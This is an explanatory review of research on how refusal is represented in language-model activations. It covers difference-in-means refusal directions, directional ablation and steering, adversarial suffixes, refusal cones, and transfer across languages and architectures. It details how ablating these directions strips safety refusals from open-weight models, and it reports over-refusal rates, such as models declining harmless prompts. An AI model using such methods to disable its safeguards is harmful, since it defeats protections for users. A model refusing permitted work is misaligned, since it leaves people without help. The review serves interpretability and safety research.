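# Safety directions in language models: how refusal is traced to activations, attacked and defended

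## How a chat model refuses, and how its activations are read and changed

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT decline some requests. If a user asks for a guide to stealing someone's identity, the assistant usually apologises and briefly explains why it can't help. Developers train this behaviour, called refusal, into their models, and researchers have tried to locate it inside the networks. They compare the numbers a model computes on harmful requests with those it computes on harmless ones, change some of these numbers while the model runs, and check whether the refusals stop. They have reached different conclusions about where refusal is located.

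### How training produces a refusal

A language model starts out as a base model, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a stretch of text. In the simplest kind of safety training, which *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes, developers train the model further on harmful queries paired with refusals. Large developers add a second stage. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI first trains the model to imitate worked examples, each of which reasons about the safety policy before it answers. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, another model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the older version of this procedure, the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

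Whether a model refuses can depend more on a request's wording than on its content. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model the same technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material in neutral terms and in blunter ones. The model fully answered the neutral version and refused the blunter one. Models also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Xue and colleagues trace this to "refusal triggers", cues in the training data that come to elicit refusals. Some of these cues are harmless, so the model also refuses harmless queries that contain them.

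*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports both errors for the same base models trained in different ways. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 65.5% of a set of harmful requests, some of them disguised, and refused 6.0% of harmless prompts that look harmful. Training on example answers cut harmful answers to 34.3% but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 59.6%. Preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, brought the rates to 1.2% and 34.4%, so a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests may also refuse many harmless ones.

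Since GPT-5, OpenAI has used a reward that multiplies two scores, one for the answer's helpfulness and one for its safety, so an unsafe answer gets no reward and a safe partial answer can get a high one. The model still refuses requests that it cannot safely meet even in part.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models with their safety-trained counterparts. The difference between harmful and harmless requests could already be read from the base models' activations, so safety training does not have to teach it from scratch. Training did not systematically sharpen the difference, but it strengthened the push towards refusing in all 18 pairs.

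### One token's path through the network

A chat model receives the user's message inside a chat template, which is fixed text that marks where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. The model is a transformer, a network that converts each token into a vector, or list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B). An activation is any such vector that the model computes for one token at a given point in the network.

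Each token keeps one running vector from the first layer to the last, and this is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. Every layer adds to it twice, first from an attention sublayer and then from a feed-forward sublayer, or MLP:

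x_mid = x + attention(x and the tokens before it)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each layer changes x to x + attention + MLP. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. Whether a reply begins with "I'm sorry" or "Sure" therefore depends on the final vector at the last token of the template.

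But the word that makes a request harmful sits several tokens earlier, and attention heads carry information forward from it. Each attention sublayer has multiple heads running in parallel. For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, mixes information from their residual streams in those proportions, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Textbooks usually describe the heads' outputs as laid end to end and multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own smaller matrix and summing the results, so a single head's output can be identified and removed. An MLP moves no information between tokens. It multiplies one token's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one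 MLP, for a total of 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs.

It follows that the final vector is the token's starting vector plus the output of every head and every MLP along the way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, point to this sum as the property that lets researchers split a prediction into the contributions of individual components. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step, as most work in the field does.)

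Although the components' outputs are added together, the components do not work independently, because each computes its output from what the earlier ones have added. Removing a head in layer 5, for example, changes the input to later layers and so changes their outputs. The effect of removing two heads together therefore may not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

### Directions and projections

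A list of 4,096 numbers specifies a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space, usually scaled to length 1. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as such directions. It draws heavily on an old observation that the word vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction represented the difference in gender.

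How far the linear representation hypothesis holds is unsettled. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circles in which language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, and finding a direction for one concept in one model does not show that other concepts or models have one. Results also depend on choosing the right concept. In a network trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear classifiers could tell black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but could tell "mine" from "yours" with 99% accuracy. Researchers therefore need to test by experiment, in each model, whether refusal is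 a direction.

The projection of an activation x onto a direction r̂, written r̂·x, measures how far x lies along r̂. We compute it by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. For example, in two dimensions instead of 4,096, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

Researchers usually find a candidate direction for refusal by taking the difference in means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations at one layer and one token position for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting direction separates the two groups by construction, but it could track harmfulness, refusal, or a blend of the two, because a chat model refuses most of the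 harmful prompts and few of the harmless ones.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Reading a projection shows only a correlation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable at that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it. An earlier layer might cause both the activations and the refusal. To test for causation, researchers have to change the activations, which they do in three main ways.

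Steering adds a multiple of a direction to an activation while the model runs: h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation, v the direction and α the strength. If v is a refusal direction, a positive α pushes the model towards refusing and a negative α towards complying. In the toy example, adding 3 times r̂ turns (2, 1) into (3.8, 3.4) and raises the projection from 2 to 5.

Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction, x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂. Here (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), whose projection on r̂ is zero, while the part perpendicular to r̂ is unchanged. Zero ablation is cruder and replaces the whole output of a component, such as one head, with zeros. A variant, mean ablation, uses the component's average output instead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled, because zero has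 no special meaning inside a network. Both kinds of ablation can give later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive.

Activation patching replaces a component's output with another value, most often one saved from a run on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Researchers first run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, replace one component's output with the saved one, and check whether the answer moves towards "Paris". Zeroing the output instead might spoil the answer for reasons unrelated to the landmark, since the output may also encode that the sentence is in English or is about a place. The two prompts share those features, so the patch tests only for the landmark. In work on refusal, the two prompts are typically a harmful request and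 a harmless one.

All three need white-box access, meaning the ability to read and change a model's weights and activations. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, but a customer who sends text to a company's server does not.

### Necessary and sufficient components

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour breaks when the component's normal output is missing. It is sufficient if restoring that output in a run where the behaviour has failed brings the behaviour back. Neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with logic gates, and the same point applies to refusal.

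Suppose a model refuses only when heads A and B are both active. Spoiling either one stops the refusal, so each is necessary. Restoring just one in a run where both are spoiled doesn't bring the refusal back, so neither is sufficient. Now suppose either head is enough. The model still refuses when only one is spoiled, so a researcher who removes heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. In real models, researchers have found "backup" heads that become active when the usual head is ablated. In one case, this compensation made up about 70% of the lost effect.

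The corresponding tests for directions are removal and addition. When Arditi and colleagues call a single direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, they mean that ablating it stops models from refusing harmful requests and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. Such findings depend on the prompts and the kind of intervention used. A set of components can also pass the sufficiency test without being the smallest or only set that does.

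### Two things called a safety vector

In most papers, a safety vector is a direction in the residual stream tied to safe behaviour. *Attributing and Exploiting Safety Vectors through Global Optimization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the term for a set of attention heads together with the values that replace their outputs. Its method, GOSV, searches for such sets.

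Deleting a direction leaves every head in place and removes only that direction from what the heads and MLPs add, while replacing a head's output removes everything the head was contributing at that point, whether or not it was related to safety.

### Attack success rate and its judges

The standard measure of whether a model has stopped refusing is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests tried that get a harmful answer. A judge, which can be a person or a program, decides which answers count. The simplest judge is a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and an attack counts as successful if none of them appears in the answer.

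Phrase matching is a poor test because it overstates how often attacks succeed. An answer that avoids every phrase on the list may be harmful, but it may also be off-topic or gibberish. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate across three models was 96.0% by phrase matching, but 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. The team examined the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

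Interventions on activations are especially prone to this error because they can damage the model as well as its refusals. When Chu and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the model produced stray words and brackets. That output contains no apology, so a phrase matcher would count it as a success.

Most recent work therefore uses a classifier, a model that takes the request and the answer and labels the answer harmful or not. Classifiers are more accurate than phrase matching, but their accuracy varies. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with human labels on 300 examples. Phrase matching agreed with the humans 56.0% of the time and wrongly reported success in 64.2% of the cases where there was none. The best judge, Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt, agreed 90.7% of the time. The classifier from *HarmBench* (Mazeika,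 Phan and colleagues, 2024), which many white-box studies rely on, agreed 78.3% of the time and had a false success rate of 26.8%. It did much better in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), where it overrated answers by an average of 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.484 for phrase matching. An ASR from this classifier is worth taking seriously, but it isn't precise enough to rank two attacks that are only a few points apart.

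An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If an attack has a 1% chance of working each time, 90 independent attempts have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Two success rates are comparable only if the attackers had the same number of tries and the same judge scored the results.

Four collections of test requests recur in this literature:

- AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, written by a language model and rather repetitive (24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions).
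- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and comes with the classifier just described.
- JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, so that it can also measure over-refusal.
- StrongREJECT has 313 requests and a scoring rule that gives zero to a refusal and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the answer is.

### The disputed question

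Researchers using these tools have traced refusal to structures of very different sizes. Arditi and colleagues find one direction. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem list other results, including two separate axes (one for recognising harm and one for acting on it), some 50 attention heads in Llama models, 5% of neurons, and a single neuron. Chu and colleagues trace refusal to about 30% of all attention heads.

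Refusal could be one direction, several directions, or a set of components, and some of these descriptions could be true together. Attention heads and MLPs all add their outputs to the same residual stream, so hundreds of them might contribute to one direction. The direction and the components would then be two descriptions of one mechanism. The components might instead contribute to several directions with different functions, in which case erasing one direction would leave part of the mechanism intact. It may also be that no direction captures what the components do.

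## The view that refusal depends on one direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues claimed that each chat model has its own single direction in the residual stream that is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The claim concerns only the residual stream, not the attention heads and MLPs that write to it. It started the dispute, and even researchers who reject it mostly use the same method.

### Extracting the direction

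The method needs no training and little data. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find candidate directions, and another 32 of each to choose among them. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. For every prompt, the team recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the instruction, because by then the model has processed the whole request but hasn't begun its reply.

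For each layer and each of these token positions, they took the difference in means,

r = μ − ν

where μ is the harmful average and ν the harmless one. Averaging washes out what is peculiar to any one prompt. Subtracting cancels whatever the two groups have in common, such as the English language and the wording of the template. What remains is the systematic difference between the groups.

Every combination of layer and position gives one candidate. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the instruction, which gives 160 candidates. The team compared them without generating full answers. Each model begins its refusals with one of a few words, so the probability p that the first token is one of those words approximates the probability of a refusal. The score is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is positive when a refusal is more likely than not.

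The team ablated each candidate and kept the one that gave the lowest score on the harmful validation prompts, among those that met three conditions. Adding the direction had to make refusal more likely than not on harmless prompts. Ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged. It also could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may represent only the word "I" at the start of "I cannot". The selected directions came from layers between about a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the network.

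### Removing and adding the direction

To induce refusal, Arditi and colleagues added the chosen vector to every token's activation at the layer it came from:

x′ = x + r

To suppress refusal, they used directional ablation with r̂, which is r scaled to length 1:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

Here r̂ᵀx is another way of writing the projection r̂·x. They ablated the direction at every layer and every token position because later attention heads and MLPs could otherwise write it back into the residual stream.

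The 13 models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and came from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3. Some had learned to refuse from example answers and others through preference optimisation. Before ablation, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Ablation removed most of these refusals. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier labelled safe fell from 97% to 15%. The final figures differ because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, when one ablated model was asked for proof that the Earth is flat, it explained that there is none.

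Adding the direction had the opposite effect on 100 harmless instructions. Gemma 7B normally lists the health benefits of yoga when asked. With the direction added, it declined and warned that yoga can be dangerous.

A model can still produce the words of a refusal after ablation. When the team asked an ablated Llama-3 8B to repeat a refusal sentence, it did so word for word. Ablation also has little effect on harmless answers. The team measured each model's loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts a text, on harmless answers it had written itself. For Llama-3 8B, ablation raised the loss from 0.195 to 0.213. Subtracting r instead suppressed refusal about as well but raised the loss to 0.441.

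This is strong evidence because the same method worked on every model the team tried, on prompts that were not used to choose the direction, and in both the removal and addition tests.

But ablation worked less well when Llama-2 models had a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message. The team tested this on a different set of 159 harmful requests, using models with the ablation built permanently into the weights, which is mathematically equivalent to ablating the activations. Without a system prompt, the attack succeeded on 79.9% of requests to Llama-2 7B and 62.9% of requests to Llama-2 70B. With Llama-2's default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, the rates fell to 22.6% and 4.4%. The rates for Qwen models barely changed, even with Llama-2's prompt. A Llama-2 model can therefore still withhold most harmful answers after it has lost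 the direction, which is some evidence against the view that refusal depends on that direction alone.

### A worked example

Suppose that activations have two dimensions instead of thousands, that the average harmful prompt sits at (3, 1), and that the average harmless prompt sits at (1, 1). Then

r = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

and r̂ = (1, 0). The second coordinate is the same in both averages, so it cancels. Adding r to the average harmless prompt gives (3, 1), exactly the average harmful prompt, which is why the model now refuses.

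Now take a harmful prompt at (2.5, 0.7). Its projection onto r̂ is 2.5, and ablation removes all of it:

(2.5, 0.7) − 2.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.7)

The second coordinate stays the same, as it should. Ablation was meant to make the later layers process a harmful prompt as they would a harmless one, but it overshoots, setting the first coordinate to 0 when harmless prompts average 1. It also moves harmless prompts, from (1, 1) to (0, 1).

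The overshoot matters more the farther the harmless prompts' average lies from 0 along r̂. When that average is close to 0, ablation moves harmful prompts almost exactly to where harmless ones already are, but when it is far from 0, ablation produces activations that the later layers have rarely or never received. The example also shows why subtraction raised the loss more than ablation did. Subtracting r moves the average harmless prompt to (−1, 1), twice as far as ablation moves it.

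### The affine correction

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that directional ablation assumes without justification that a behaviour is absent at zero. Typical activations often lie far from zero, and most behaviours in a network are typically present to some degree. The three researchers propose measuring refusal from the harmless mean instead, which adds a constant term and makes the measure an affine rather than linear function of the activation.

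In the example, measuring from zero gives the prompt at (2.5, 0.7) a refusal level of 2.5 / 2 = 1.25, which is higher than the 1 that the average harmful prompt should have. Measuring from the harmless mean gives (2.5 − 1) / 2 = 0.75, so the prompt lies three-quarters of the way from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one.

Their edit follows from two requirements. A setting α of 0 should put the average edited activation at the harmless mean along r, and a setting of 1 should put it at the harmful mean. The first requirement means that the edit has to restore the harmless mean's own component after removing the prompt's. The second fixes the length of r as the full distance between the two means. The result is

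x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx) + r̂(r̂ᵀν) + αr

With α = 0, the harmful prompt goes to (1, 0.7) and the average harmless prompt stays where it was. The table compares the edits.

| Edit | Harmful prompt | Average harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2.5, 0.7) | (1, 1) |
| Subtract r | (0.5, 0.7) | (−1, 1) |
| Directional ablation | (0, 0.7) | (0, 1) |
| Affine edit, α = 0 | (1, 0.7) | (1, 1) |
| Add r | (4.5, 0.7) | (3, 1) |
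| Affine edit, α = 1 | (3, 0.7) | (3, 1) |

The affine edit brings both prompts to the same point along r, while plain addition leaves them at different points, so the effect of addition depends on the prompt as well as the setting.

Marshall and colleagues tried the affine edit on ten models. It helped most clearly on a version of RWKV v5, a recurrent network that processes text through a running memory instead of attention. Directional ablation reduced this model's output to strings of digits and fragments, whereas the affine edit produced coherent text. On Llama 3 8B, the edit controlled refusal more consistently than plain addition did, but not perfectly, since settings a little below 0 and a little above 1 worked better than 0 and 1 themselves. In some other models, every method had difficulty controlling refusal fully. The team suggests that the extracted vectors may be flawed, or that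 removing a direction may not fully erase the concept. A more sophisticated method of linear erasure did not help and often made results worse.

The correction can be improved. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, found that last-layer activations cluster far from zero, which makes plain ablation work poorly there. They also found that the affine edit alters more harmless answers than correcting the direction does.

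The affine correction fixes how researchers remove the direction, but doesn't dispute the claim that refusal depends on one direction. A failed ablation is therefore weak evidence against that claim, because it may have failed only because researchers chose the wrong zero point.

### How one adversarial suffix affects the direction

An adversarial suffix is a string, usually gibberish, that an attacker finds by automated search and appends to a harmful request so that the model answers it. If refusal depends on one direction, a suffix that stops refusal should reduce the model's activation along that direction, even though the attacker never looked for the direction.

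Arditi and colleagues tested this on Qwen 1.8B with one adversarial suffix that worked on many requests. They ran each of 128 harmful requests unchanged, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction, which is the projection divided by the activation's length. The similarity was high for the unchanged requests and for those with random strings, but the suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests.

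The team also looked for the cause by projecting each attention head's output onto r̂, which measures how much the head contributes to the direction. They picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. These heads normally attend to the request, but when the suffix was present they attended mostly to the suffix, and their contribution to the direction fell steeply.

The experiment connects the direction to an attack that works through the prompt alone, and it shows one way the harmful part of a request can fail to reach the last token. However, it covers only one suffix and one small model, because suffixes that work across many prompts and models proved hard to find. Because the experiment consists only of measurements, it also doesn't rule out that the suffix stops refusal in other ways.

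### What the direction might represent

Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof. Their extraction procedure relies on several heuristics, and they think it is probably not the best one. They call the vector a "refusal direction" because of what it does, and say that it could equally represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning.

One of their own results casts doubt on the name "refusal" for this direction. They took the direction from four chat models and measured it in the corresponding base models, which have had no safety training and don't refuse. Harmful prompts scored high on it and harmless prompts low, much as in the chat models. So in a base model the direction must track something other than refusal, most likely some aspect of harmfulness. This fits Weng and colleagues' finding that base models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

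The method also does not show that the direction is the only one. It picks the best of many candidates, and that candidate's success does not show whether the others would work too. Later researchers have described cones of directions that control refusal, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, though these share a common component.

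### Later models

The team also warned that larger or later models might behave differently, but so far the basic finding has been reproduced in several newer ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted the direction in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and again found that removing it lowered refusal and adding it raised refusal. It compared prompts the model had refused with prompts it had answered, instead of harmful prompts with harmless ones, so the finding doesn't depend on the original way of sorting prompts.

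In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) studied models that replace each MLP with several smaller networks, called experts. A router sends each token through only a few experts, so different prompts take different paths. Attacks that subtracted the refusal direction still succeeded between 65% and 95% of the time in three such models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, with and without safety instructions in the system prompt.

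They then asked whether one expert produces the direction. A vector from a single expert's output achieved on average 78% of the full direction's effect when the search could choose any layer and token position, but only 54% when it had to use the same layer and position as the full direction. A single expert therefore carries much of the signal, but the residual stream carries more, which is consistent with several components writing to it. The router's preference for an expert on harmful prompts did not reliably predict whether that expert would yield a useful vector.

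*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that when models reason before they answer, this written reasoning, or chain of thought, disrupts simple steering along the direction. The evidence that newer models in general resist such interventions is weaker. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), removing directions left more refusals in the newer model in three of four main pairs, but the overall difference disappeared once the results were adjusted for how often the unmodified models refused.

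### Transfer to networks without attention

In a transformer, attention heads move information about a request's harmfulness to the last token. A state-space model has no attention heads and instead updates a fixed-size state with each token. If refusal were a by-product of attention, a state-space model would have to represent it in some other way.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested whether a transformer's refusal direction also works in a state-space model. They couldn't copy it directly, because separately trained networks don't necessarily use the same coordinates. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, had already seen direct copying fail with diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. One direction controlled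 refusal in these models too, but it had no effect when copied into an ordinary language model.

Bosco and Srinivasan therefore ran the same harmful and harmless prompts through both networks and looked for the rotation R that best matches the first network's activations, X, to the second's, Y:

minimise ‖RX − Y‖, subject to RᵀR = I

The condition RᵀR = I means that R preserves all lengths and angles, so it can turn the first network's space but cannot stretch or bend it. The researchers rotated the refusal direction of Llama-3.1-8B into the space of Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, and removed it there. Attack success rose from 10.5% to 44.0%. Removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction gave 41.5%, and removing a random direction gave 9.0%.

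Results for other networks were more mixed. RWKV-6 is recurrent, and Zamba2 combines state-space blocks with attention. All directions in this table come from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Network and place of removal | Unmodified | Rotated direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space blocks | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
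| Zamba2, attention blocks | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The RWKV-6 result is weaker than it looks because intervening on a random direction also eliminates about a third of the refusals. The effect at Zamba2's attention blocks is too small to be decisive.

A rotation can turn any direction into any other, and Bosco and Srinivasan fitted theirs to harmful and harmless prompts together, so a good fit will carry one network's average difference between the two close to the other's almost automatically. The match is therefore weak support for their conclusion that the networks share one representation of refusal, which they base on the argument that a rotation can't create a direction that isn't there. Their better evidence comes from kinds of harm that they left out of the fitting. They trained a classifier to recognise harmful prompts from the transformer's activations and rotated it into Falcon-Mamba.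 On the hardest such category it scored 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier trained on Falcon-Mamba itself scored 0.78. When they fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts, the score fell to 0.33. The two networks therefore seem to arrange harmful and harmless requests in similar ways.

Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction stopped fewer than half of its refusals. The direction matters, but it seems to account for less of the behaviour than in the transformers of 2024. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different judges and removed the direction in different places.

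Where researchers measured the direction also mattered. Bosco and Srinivasan got a usable direction from a block's output, before it was added to the residual stream. When they took the direction from the stream itself, which holds the sum of everything added so far, amplifying it strongly made the model repeat itself. Once they had a good direction, it made no clear difference whether they added it at the block's output or in the stream.

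### Transfer across languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the harmful and harmless prompts into 13 other languages, including German, Chinese, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. Ablating the English direction made models comply with harmful requests in all 13. The team then extracted directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and ablated them in three models. Compliance in the other languages approached or exceeded 90%, whichever language the direction came from. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel, so the model uses close to a single direction for all of them.

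Yet unmodified models refuse much less reliably in some languages than in others. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the activations for harmful and harmless prompts lying closer together outside English, so that harmful prompts produce a weaker signal along the direction. This can't be the full explanation, because by their measure the two kinds of prompt were better separated in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet the same model complied with only 3.5% of the harmful requests in German.

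Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma-2 9B cut compliance to 0% in most languages, but Yoruba was again the exception, with compliance falling only from 58% to 28%.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Qwen2.5-14B in three other languages with little training data to see whether they behave like Yoruba. The unmodified model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, compared with 4.9% in English.

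Belarusian behaved much like English. Ablating the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian to 99%, and ablating the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English to 93%. Ablating the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English, where compliance reached only 6%, and it lowered compliance in Bashkir from 88% to 72%. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model barely refuses are too weak or noisy to control refusal in any language. This is somewhat too strong for Tajik, because ablating its direction raised compliance to 33% in English and 72% in Belarusian.

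This is likely because difference in means can only find a refusal signal that is already there. In a language where the model answers nine out of ten harmful requests, few of the activations in the harmful average come from refusals, so subtracting the harmless average mostly leaves other differences between the two sets of prompts. Adding the English direction supplies only part of the missing signal, reducing compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

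## The view that refusal has several directions and is separate from recognising harm

Arditi and colleagues left open whether other directions also control refusal, and whether the one they found represents refusal or the harm that prompts it. Later researchers have challenged the single-direction view. Some found many directions that control refusal, and others found that a model can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it.

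### Directions found by gradient descent

Researchers using the difference in means first measure how two groups of activations differ, then test whether that difference controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead specified what a refusal direction should do and searched for a direction that does it.

Their definition has two parts. Adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely. Ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, while its behaviour on harmless requests stays the same. The search starts from a random direction r and leaves the model's weights alone. At each step it computes a loss, a number that measures how far r falls short:

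L = λ₁L_ablation + λ₂L_addition + λ₃L_retain

L_ablation is high if the model still tends to refuse harmful requests after ablation, and L_addition is high if it still tends to answer harmless ones after addition. L_retain is high if ablation changes the model's predictions on harmless requests. The λs weight the three terms. Each step of gradient descent calculates how the loss changes with each entry of r, shifts r slightly to lower the loss as fast as possible, and rescales r to length 1.

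In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, ablating a direction trained this way suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means, with fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 unmodified, 52.8 after ablation of the difference in means, and 56.7 after ablation of the trained direction. Across seven models, the drop in score was on average 40% smaller with the trained direction than with the difference in means.

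So averaging doesn't find the best direction. This alone doesn't contradict the single-direction view, because the two methods could be approximating the same direction with different accuracy.

### Refusal cones

The more serious challenge is that Wollschläger and colleagues found whole regions of directions that control refusal. They call such a region a cone. It consists of every non-negative combination of a few basis vectors, which have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other:

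r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). The coefficients can't be negative because adding −b₁ would push the model away from refusing. The basis vectors have to be perpendicular because the search might otherwise return the same direction several times.

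To find a cone, the team sampled random directions inside it, computed the same loss for those directions and for the basis vectors, and adjusted all the basis vectors together. They included the basis vectors in the loss because these form the cone's edges, where control over refusal tends to fail first.

The team then sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time on the harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. But control over refusal weakened as they added dimensions, and in the larger cones, more of the sampled directions suppressed few refusals when ablated. In the Qwen2.5 family, the decline was faster in small models, perhaps because a residual stream of 1,536 numbers has less room for separate directions than one of 5,120. In Gemma 2 2B, control dropped markedly beyond four dimensions. Five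 dimensions is therefore a rough limit on what the search could find, not a count of the refusal directions in a model.

Different directions in a cone also worked on different prompts. For Gemma 2 2B, the team sampled a few directions and picked the most effective one for each prompt. This suppressed more refusals than using one direction to generate the same number of randomly varied answers and picking the best, although the advantage disappeared in larger samples.

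### Representational independence

Perpendicular directions look as if they ought to be independent. If r·v = 0, then ablating v leaves the projection on r unchanged:

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x − (v·x)(r·v) = r·x

However, this holds only at the point of ablation. The next layer computes its outputs from the altered activation, so it may add less along r. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means and found that ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

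They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They added a penalty for such changes to the loss and searched for directions one at a time, each independent of all the earlier ones. Several suppressed clearly more refusals than a random direction did, though each new one tended to work less well.

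The best evidence that these directions function differently comes from ablating them together. In Gemma 2 2B, refusals fell further with each additional direction the team ablated, and ablating four or more reduced refusals more than ablating the difference-in-means direction did. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

Gradient descent might find a direction that the model never uses. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for adversarial suffixes that reduce the activations' similarity with one of the independent directions. The suffixes got harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. This shows that text can change activations along the direction, but because the team searched for that effect, it doesn't show that ordinary requests trigger refusal through it. They also point out that they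 trained every direction on the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Eleven categories of refusal

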